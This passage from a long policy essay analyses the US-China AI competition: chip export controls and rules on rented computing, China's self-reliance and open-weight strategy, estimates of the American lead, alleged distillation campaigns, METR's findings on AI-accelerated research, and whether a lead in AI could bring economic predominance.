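Three weeks later, on October 7, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this thinking into rules. Under the rules described in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), companies needed a license to sell China the most advanced computing chips or the machines for making them, and Americans needed one to help certain Chinese chip plants. BIS would normally refuse licenses for Chinese-owned plants that made processors of the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or newer. It set similar thresholds for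 memory chips.

BIS justified the rules by pointing to Chinese weapons, military planning and surveillance. A government worried only about missiles could have written much the same text, so the first controls do not prove that officials expected AI to decide who leads the world. The controls also came almost two months before the release of ChatGPT, and Transformer reports that ideas about imminent AGI and decisive advantage spread among Biden's officials after that release. Those ideas therefore explain the later expansion of the controls better than their introduction.

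Each extension closed a gap in the rules before it. In October 2023 BIS barred shipments of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China. Chinese companies then rented computing power in foreign data centers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented computing power could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

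On November 16, 2026, BIS moved to restrict renting as well. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that sellers need a license if they know that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips provide. That threshold is small next to the clusters that train leading models. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of renting, which surprised many of the companies involved.

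Congress may go further. On December 4, 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills into the annual defense package. The AI Overwatch Act would block the sale of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to be trackable. The Match Act would restrict more of the chipmaking tools sold by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, after a period of negotiation with their governments.

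### Selling American AI to the world

David Sacks measures winning by market share, and he put the winning share at 80 percent of the world market. By that measure, every refused sale is a potential loss, because a Chinese company might gain the customer. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reports that in May 2025 Sacks cited the need to win the race as a reason to export advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. An executive order that July directed the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American chips, models and applications abroad.

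The two ideas of winning conflicted over chip sales to China. In November 2025 the White House blocked the sale of the B30A, a weakened version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*. A month later Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than China had been allowed before but one generation behind Blackwell. In return the U.S. government would receive a payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the formal rule of January 13 and the accompanying 25 percent tariff.

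Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials apparently hoped good but slightly outdated chips would keep Chinese companies buying from Nvidia and slow the growth of Chinese suppliers, while the newest chips kept America ahead. The policy was a compromise between withholding chips and selling them, and it did neither well. By February 24, 2026, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By November, Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed version.

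Money and personal access also influenced these decisions. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that a bill giving American buyers first claim on chips disappeared from the 2025 defense package after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. The H200 decision followed within weeks. A year later, Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. A scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent gave supporters of tighter controls their opening, though beliefs about AI had changed much less than the politics over that year.

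### Fewer rules at home and none from abroad

Anyone who thinks a few months could decide the contest will see a safety rule that delays a new model by that long as dangerous. The Trump administration has largely acted on this view. Trump quickly rescinded a Biden order that required AI companies to report basic safety information, then told officials to change any policy that might hold AI back (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Lawfare, 2026). The AI Action Plan called for removing more barriers. Washington has also resisted attempts by individual states to regulate AI and left the matter to Congress (Ferguson, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026).

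This administration has also cut rules in industries where nobody talks of a race, so it might have deregulated AI anyway. It can cite the race to persuade people who would otherwise want to wait for evidence that a system is safe.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. A country that expects to win a permanent advantage would lose most of the benefit if an international body could restrain it. If it expected no permanent winner, it could judge such a body by ordinary standards, such as what it cost and whether China would obey it.

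### China's strategy

China's effort to make its own chips predates the American export controls, but the controls made it urgent. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Beijing has contributed to that growth by telling companies to avoid Nvidia's products. After Trump approved the H200 for export, it encouraged them to buy American chips only when "absolutely necessary", and regulators considered requiring companies that imported H200s to show that they were buying Chinese chips too.

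Under this policy, Chinese labs must use worse hardware while domestic suppliers improve. A government that expected AGI to settle the balance of power within two or three years would probably have bought every H200 it could get and worried about its own industry later. Any fear that Washington would cut off the supply again would have been a reason to stockpile. Beijing's reluctance is some of the better evidence that it is planning for a long competition.

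Chinese companies have been less patient. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear power station, ended up in China.

The second part of the strategy is diffusion, which does not depend on having the world's best model. The AI+ Initiative aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China already installs more industrial robots than any other country, and it hopes automation will make up for an aging workforce.

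China's main asset abroad is its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Giving models away suits a country short of chips, because the users supply the computers. It also makes Chinese technology a starting point for developers who cannot afford American services. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites heavy use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies.

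Open weights give China some influence, but they are better for winning users than for coercing them. Developers who build on a Chinese model may adopt its technical conventions and political omissions, and they may later buy Chinese hardware or services. But Beijing cannot switch off a model that users have already downloaded, whereas an American company can close a customer's account. Singh reports that Chinese developers worry that Washington will restrict their models.

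China has also set up an international AI organization. On July 26, 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai, according to CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025). On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping announced in Shanghai that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had been established. In the official text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), he presents WAICO as an answer to the needs of poorer countries and says that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

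Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars over five years, joint centers with regional bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training offer is modest, at seven or eight places per country per year if spread over the 130 or so members of the developing world's main bloc at the UN.

In the more ambitious part of the speech, Xi asked for an early global agreement on AI governance and technical standards, with an important role for the UN, and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. A rule against such overstretching would undercut American export controls. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, described the speech as AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. If WAICO succeeded, China would gain a limited kind of hegemony,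 a leading part in writing the rules, without first having the best models. But Xi was speaking to foreign guests, so his talk of sharing is weak evidence of what he expects a lead in AI to bring.

### Five races instead of one

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation think Washington has concentrated too much on one part of the competition. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they summarize an argument they made in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. They count five races and say both countries lose the last one.

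| Race | Kahl and Mitre's assessment | What they want Washington to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the best AI | A narrow and fragile American lead | Support the labs, enforce export controls, prevent espionage |
| Using AI in defense and intelligence | America buys slowly; China can direct civilian technology to its army | Develop tools jointly with AI companies |
| Using AI in the economy | America is strong in software; China is ahead in manufacturing | Subsidize industrial AI and retrain workers |
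| Supplying AI to the world | America serves rich partners; China offers poorer countries cheap systems | Help finance digital infrastructure in developing countries |
| Cutting corners on safety | Both countries are tempted | Prepare for disasters and cooperate narrowly with China |

Kahl went further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), arguing that the two countries are pursuing different kinds of leadership and that an advantage in one area does not automatically carry over to another. American companies might keep the lead in the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper systems around the world and put AI into factories, vehicles and infrastructure. He calls this outcome asymmetric bipolarity and thinks it more plausible than a decisive victory for either side. He also thinks the H200 decision made it more likely, because better chips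 would help Chinese companies in the areas where they were already strong.

Kahl's account fits what the two governments have been doing, but it assumes that a lead in models gives a country little advantage in the other races. If American AI became good enough to design better robots and run factories, the race in models could decide the other three. People who expect an intelligence explosion predict this, and Kahl's evidence about present strengths cannot rule it out.

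A state that agreed with Kahl would still compete. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, says he is skeptical only of decisive strategic advantage. He wants the United States to expand its power supply, revive its manufacturing, and work out how companies and workers can use AI. A state that agreed with Kahl might also keep some export controls. It would probably aim them at military users and seek a fixed lead, as Washington did before 2022, and it could let a safety test take an extra three months.

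### Export controls as a security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its safety make others feel less safe, and their response alarms the first state. The chip controls have set off several rounds of this cycle.

In 2022 American officials saw themselves as responding to China. One of them cited Beijing's goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030 and said China was using advanced computing to modernize its military. On October 8, the day after the controls appeared, China's foreign ministry said Washington was abusing them to preserve its technological hegemony. Beijing had grounds for suspicion, because in his September speech Sullivan had praised the sanctions that forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in military equipment, and had described export controls as a way to impose costs on adversaries. China responded by speeding up work on its own chips, which gave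 Americans who feared being overtaken another reason to tighten the rules.

In December 2024, Biden widened the limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, and China responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard materials. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that Beijing classed them as "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Washington had defended its own controls on similar grounds. China produces 99 percent of the world's raw gallium. American officials treated US reliance on Chinese minerals as a danger to national security and urged other countries to find new suppliers.

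In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven rare earth elements, this time in a dispute over Trump's tariffs, and it added further restrictions in October. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) credits these measures with helping make Washington back down. Trump and Xi reached a truce in late October, and China suspended many of the controls for a year. Both governments had now seen how much damage a rival could do by withholding supplies, and each had more reason to depend less on the other.

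The United States and China clashed again in November 2026 over an American rule on rented computing. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was closing a way around existing restrictions. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and breaking an understanding between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

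A week later, though, Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban until January 27, 2027. The economist Alicia García Herrero, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thought China needed to stop the controls from escalating and saw Trump as its best hope of doing so. The extension was short, and China kept its ban on sales to the American military. Still, it shows that a government may choose not to retaliate when it has a truce to protect.

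The chip dispute only partly fits the textbook security dilemma, in which both states want only to be safe and each mistakes the other's caution for aggression. When Washington says it wants the largest possible lead, Beijing can feel threatened without misreading anything. The belief in a decisive winner makes the dilemma much harder to resolve, because if second place is unsafe, one country can be safe only by leaving the other in danger. A government that did not hold this belief could say how much of a lead was enough, and its rival would then know where the export controls would end.

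### Do the controls buy time?

Defenders of the controls mostly accept that China will eventually make good chips but want to delay it. Manufacturing evidence supports the claim that the controls slow China down. Because China cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has to push older machines to their limit. According to industry insiders in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026), only about 40 percent of the chips on each wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80 percent. SMIC therefore has to process about twice as many wafers to get the same number of usable chips. One analyst in the article thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot make their circuits any smaller with the tools they have.

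Chinese labs also work hard to get American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. This partly supports defenders of the export controls, since it suggests that Chinese chips are still a poor substitute, but it also means that the controls have serious gaps.

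CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* recounts the main objection to the October 2022 rules, which critics raised before the rules appeared. They argued that Chinese chip designers had struggled because customers preferred Nvidia, so banning Nvidia would give them the sales they needed to improve. The limits on chipmaking tools partly addressed this objection, because designers still need a factory able to make their chips. But Chinese toolmakers have benefited in the same way as the designers, and their share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026.

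Some of the evidence against the controls is weaker than it looks. Chinese suppliers have half of the domestic AI chip market, but a supplier's share also rises when its strongest competitor has to leave. The Asia Society observes that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while Washington was tightening the rules. It might have narrowed faster without them, and there is no comparison case to test this.

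The controls have probably slowed China down, but they have also given it a stronger reason to build its own industry and a protected market in which to do so. Whether they benefit the United States overall depends on how soon AI's largest effects arrive. If AI begins to speed up AI research in the next few years, delaying China by a year or two could outweigh almost any drawback, and a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry in 2035 would come too late to matter. If AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, the United States will have given up customers and leverage for a brief lead.

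## How large is the lead in AI, and could it last?

American AI models are about 3 percent ahead of Chinese ones. In time, the United States leads China by about five months, and it has seven times as much computing power. China is ahead in electricity and trains more of the world's top AI researchers.

### The latest figures

The gap is widest in computing power (compute). Segal puts the United States' share of the world's AI chip cluster capacity in May 2025 at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. *The Myth of the AI Race*, from January 2026, counts by company instead of by country and gives American companies roughly 70 percent and Chinese companies 10 percent, or seven to one. Chinese companies also rent machines abroad, and a count by country credits a data center in Malaysia to Malaysia even if a Chinese company is using it.

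The best-known figure for the American lead over China in AI models is 2.7 percent, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The report uses data from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and which turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the Chinese score, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

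The Next Web (2026) put the 2.7 percent gap on Arena next to gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points from May 2023, but the older gaps are differences in scores on other tests, so the comparison can't show that the American lead has collapsed. On Arena, the gap was only 5 points in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 nearly caught the best OpenAI model, and it has gone up and down since. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena rank may partly reflect tuning for the site.

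Estimates of the time lag are rougher. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, June 2026) says Chinese labs tend to trail "by just months". Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, thought China was behind "but not by years". The Arena scores allow a slightly more exact guess. The best American score rose by 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month, so a 39-point gap corresponds to about five months. That guess depends on how well Arena's voters judge the models, and both countries have released stronger models since March.

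From 2013 to 2024, companies spent about four times as much on AI in the United States as in China. These totals leave out most government funding, which probably matters more in China. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal money for nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. A country with plenty of generating capacity can start using new chips sooner, but for now China lacks the chips. National output also doesn't show whether a particular data center can get a connection.

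The evidence on talent is mixed. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. According to The Next Web, the flow of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. That figure covers new arrivals, so American labs could stay well staffed for years after the inflow that built them has mostly stopped.

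### Why the models are closer than the computing power

A country with a fifth of the leader's computing power can build models nearly as good, partly because returns to compute diminish. Performance tends to improve by a similar amount each time a developer multiplies its compute by the same factor, so a model trained on five times the hardware is better, but far less than five times better. National totals are also a poor guide to the size of the largest single training run. American companies use much of their hardware to answer customers' requests, so a Chinese lab that devotes most of its chips to one model can come closer to the largest American training runs than it would if both countries used their chips the same way.

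The tests are also bad at showing differences between the best models. *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as already marginal for drafting text, summarizing or writing routine code. Someone who asks models on Arena for a summary may be unable to tell that one is much better at research.

Small differences in a measure called pretraining loss can accompany large differences in what AI models can do. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports a loss on the company's own computer code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was a useful chatbot, but a model at about 0.76, only 0.15 lower, began producing groundbreaking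 results in mathematics and could solve problems mathematicians had thought about for years. OpenAI could not have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Two models with the same loss can also differ greatly in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries many approaches and developers reward the ones that work.

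Public comparisons also cover only released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Chinese labs may also be holding models back. The gap between the leading labs' internal models could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap shown on leaderboards.

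### How followers catch up

Ideas spread most easily. DeepSeek's R1 introduced a new way of training models to reason, and researchers anywhere could learn from it. OpenAI notes that AI researchers have often missed simple insights for years. Such insights are also easy to pass on, since a single employee who changes jobs can share them with a new employer.

Countries behind the leader also benefit somewhat as training comes to require less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. A country with a fifth of the leader's hardware could then reach the leader's present level in about a year and a half without buying more chips. The leader would have advanced by then, so more efficient training does more to help other countries reach earlier levels of AI than to help them catch up with the leader.

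Espionage could close the gap much faster. A spy who stole a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the model without having to train it, but would still need chips to run it. With a fifth of the hardware, China could run only about a fifth as many copies of the same model, which would matter a lot if AI were doing most of the work. Stolen research methods would probably be more useful in the long run, since the thief could use them to build the next model.

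American officials complain most about distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory issued on September 8, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used gray-market intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

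The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

The advisory gives little evidence for its claims, some of which are hard to assess from outside, and at least one detail is wrong as written. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion tokens from distillation would be a tiny part of the total. They could still matter a lot, because worked examples of good reasoning are far more useful than ordinary text, and the advisory mostly describes their use in the later stages of training. Distillation probably helps Chinese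 labs turn a good base model into a very good product, but it is a less convincing explanation of how they built the base model.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation was groundless in fact and law, and that distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. It also said American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards and of seeking a monopoly over computing power. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports a threat of "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

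The reply was more a defence of distillation in general than a denial of particular cases. The charge of double standards has some basis, since Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. But distillation can still matter to the balance between the two countries even if others do it too.

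On the day of the advisory, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that because the Chinese distill American models, they "can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). He is right that a company can't overtake the models it copies by copying alone, but it can also do original research. And China only has to stay close to prevent a unipolar world. The acting head of CISA warned that distillation threatened to close the gap, as Help Net Security reports in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

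American companies can defend themselves against distillation. The agencies suggest limiting how much of a model's reasoning a suspected distiller can see, or quietly sending the distiller's requests to a weaker model. The surest defense is not to sell the best model, but then the company gives up the revenue that funds the next one.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A leader could pull away from its followers if its AI made its own research much faster. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true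 figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

On an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and it attributes most of the present speed-up to AI. It saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. When METR included models from all developers, the rate of improvement rose by a factor of only 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead of other developers, but METR says it could also arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

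Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how this could be true when the pace of progress has only doubled. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so labor alone would have to rise four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate of the increase in labor to about tenfold.

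Her model also gives a rough estimate of how much a shortage of chips would slow a rival. A country with equally good researchers and AI assistants but a fifth of the leader's compute for experiments would make discoveries at about 45 percent of the leader's pace (0.45 is the square root of one-fifth). But the assistants run on chips too, so if AI did nearly all the work and the country could also run only a fifth as many copies, its pace would fall to a fifth of the leader's. Automating research therefore makes a lead in compute more valuable. The calculation ignores rivals' ability to copy the leader, which is one reason Chinese models have stayed much closer to the leader's than it implies.

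In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is not improving this fast at real work, where tasks are messier than benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could finish with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. This does not contradict METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks, but it suggests how the acceleration might level off. If AI gets very good at the well-specified parts of research, the messier parts will take up most of the time.

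The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models appears to have begun falling much faster in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. In that fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A sevenfold change in this measure is not a sevenfold change in AI progress. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is consistent with the numbers, since the loss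 fell by 0.23 in about four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, or 0.06 a year, and a long stall followed by a catch-up would produce a similar bend. Measurement errors could also contribute. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a possible problem with how OpenAI adjusted for a change in how its models split up text, and notes that the company tested them on a small amount of data.

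METR's report on Anthropic is therefore better evidence that AI is speeding up research than OpenAI's curve, even though the curve looks steeper. Neither covers Chinese labs, which have not opened their records to an outside group in the same way.

Secrecy could help a leader keep its gains. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving others a "road map", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Secrecy also hides the size of the lead. The thezvi post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, an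 argument that the internal models rule out.

But Anthropic's reason for secrecy also implies that its methods are easy to copy, since there would be little point in hiding information that rivals couldn't use. A lead that depends on such secrets can disappear as soon as they leak.

### The arithmetic of a lead

If AI progress speeds up, a country can keep the same lead in time while its lead in capability grows. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, the capability lead is the time lead multiplied by the leader's pace relative to the old one. At the old pace, an eight-month lead equals eight months of progress. At double the pace it equals sixteen, because the leader made sixteen months' worth of progress in those eight months.

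The formula applies only after the leader has kept up the new speed for a period as long as its lead. Four months after the speed-up, a rival still moving at the old pace would need twelve months to reach the point the leader had reached.

After that, the result depends on what the follower does. The table shows where the two stand a year later if the leader starts eight months ahead and its pace doubles.

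| Follower's pace | Gap in months of old progress | Gap in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles at the same time as the leader's | 8 | 4 |
| Doubles eight months later | 16 | 8 |
| Stays at the old pace | 20 | 10 |
| Rises at once to 2.5 times the old pace, thanks to copying | 2 | 1 |

If the follower speeds up at the same time, the leader gains no further ground, and the follower needs half as long to reach any level the leader has reached. This could happen if the speed-up came from AI tools that anyone could buy or distill. A follower that must first build its own research AI will speed up eight months late, by which time the gap will have grown to sixteen months of progress at the original pace. The gap then stays that size because both countries are moving at the same speed. To shrink it, the follower would have to move faster than the leader for a while.

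Continued acceleration would produce the growing gap that the dominance doctrine depends on. If the leader's pace doubled every eight months and a rival followed the same path eight months behind, the gap would grow from 16 to 32 to 64 months of progress at the original pace. METR found one doubling at Anthropic, which is far from enough to produce that pattern.

Measuring a lead in months is also less precise than the arithmetic makes it look, because progress is uneven. In OpenAI's data, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell quickly. Sixteen months could therefore include very little of the progress in pretraining since GPT-4, or nearly all of it.

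### Will the best AI be easy to copy?

Jake Sullivan called for the largest possible lead in a 2022 speech, but he treated the value of a lead as an open question in a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay with Tal Feldman. They described eight possible worlds, based on three things that American strategists don't know. These are whether AI will advance to superintelligence or remain limited and uneven, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or is content to follow and put its effort elsewhere.

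A unipolar outcome is plausible in few of these scenarios. If breakthroughs are easy to copy, even superintelligence would reach a second country within months. Dan Wang expects something like this, and compares it to the United States losing its monopoly on the atomic bomb. That monopoly lasted four years, as Drexel points out, which is far longer than any current estimate of the American lead in AI. If breakthroughs are hard to copy but AI remains limited, the leader will keep its advantage, but in a technology that matters less. China's intentions matter less than the other two uncertainties, because a country that isn't racing can still copy breakthroughs if they are easy to copy.

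Drexel thinks either side is unlikely to pull far ahead and stay there, partly because even many optimistic researchers had come to doubt that AI would rapidly improve itself. That argument is weaker now because he made it about four months before METR's report. His other reason, that China has been a fast and successful follower, has held up better.

Mark Leonard, director of the European Council on Foreign Relations think tank, goes further and claims that AI will become a commodity like wheat or copper, which buyers can get from many sellers at much the same quality. If he is right, making the best models will bring little lasting power, and countries will compete over how well they use AI.

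The Arena scores partly support Leonard. In March 2026 the top four American companies were within 25 points of each other, a difference voters would hardly have noticed, and Alibaba and DeepSeek were not far behind. But Stanford HAI also found that the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one had grown from 7 points in August 2024 to 49. In a commodity market, that gap should have shrunk. Leonard's view may hold for year-old AI but not for the newest, which is the only kind that could give one country a decisive advantage.

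His side would gain clear support if Chinese or open-weight models matched each new American ability within a few months, including abilities that American companies had never offered for sale. The same would be true if the price of the best models fell close to the cost of running them, as happens when sellers have nothing special to offer.

A growing time lag would count against him, especially on long research tasks that Arena's voters never see. So would a lag that stayed at five months while American labs doubled their pace, because the gap in capability would have doubled. If the leading companies began to keep their best models permanently for their own use, that would suggest they valued the lead more than the sales.

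The campaign against distillation may show how much Chinese models depend on copying American ones. If American companies block distillation and Chinese models fall well behind during 2027, copying was responsible for much of their progress, and the lead is easier to protect than it has seemed. If Chinese models keep up anyway, their progress comes from their own research or from ideas that no company can keep secret for long.

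## Could a lead in AI become economic predominance?

A country gains little from having the best AI until it uses that AI to produce more, earn more or fight better. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, and Japan led in memory chips in the 1980s, but neither became the world's largest economy. Anyone who expects a lead in AI to become a lead in power needs to explain why AI would differ from these cases.

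### Inventing first or spreading widest

According to the standard "leading-sector" account of how great powers rise, which the historian Paul Kennedy helped to popularize, the country that first adopts a disruptive technology in key industries becomes dominant in the global economy (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Britain is the usual example, because new inventions transformed its textile and iron industries before those of its rivals. On this account, the country with the best AI labs and the most profitable AI companies would be best placed to become dominant.

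Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects the standard story that economic predominance goes to the country that pioneers a new technology in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks it goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, most widely through its economy. In a 2025 interview with ECIPE, a think tank in Brussels, Ding said he had studied past industrial revolutions for lessons about AI, and that all the evidence pointed away from the standard story.

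The second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, is a good test because the two theories predict different winners. German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes and were very strong in electrical equipment, so Germany should have come first if an early monopoly of new industries was decisive. The United States became the leading economy instead. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers carried from gunmaking into sewing machines, bicycles and farm equipment. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and companies agreed on common standards, such as those for screw threads, so a method that worked in one industry could move easily to the next.

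This case favors Ding, though the United States also benefited from a larger population than Germany's, a continent-sized market and plenty of cheap raw materials. Germany's new industries also made it much more powerful, even if they did not make it first. Neither country's rise produced a unipolar order. By 1914 the United States had the largest economy, but there were still several great powers.

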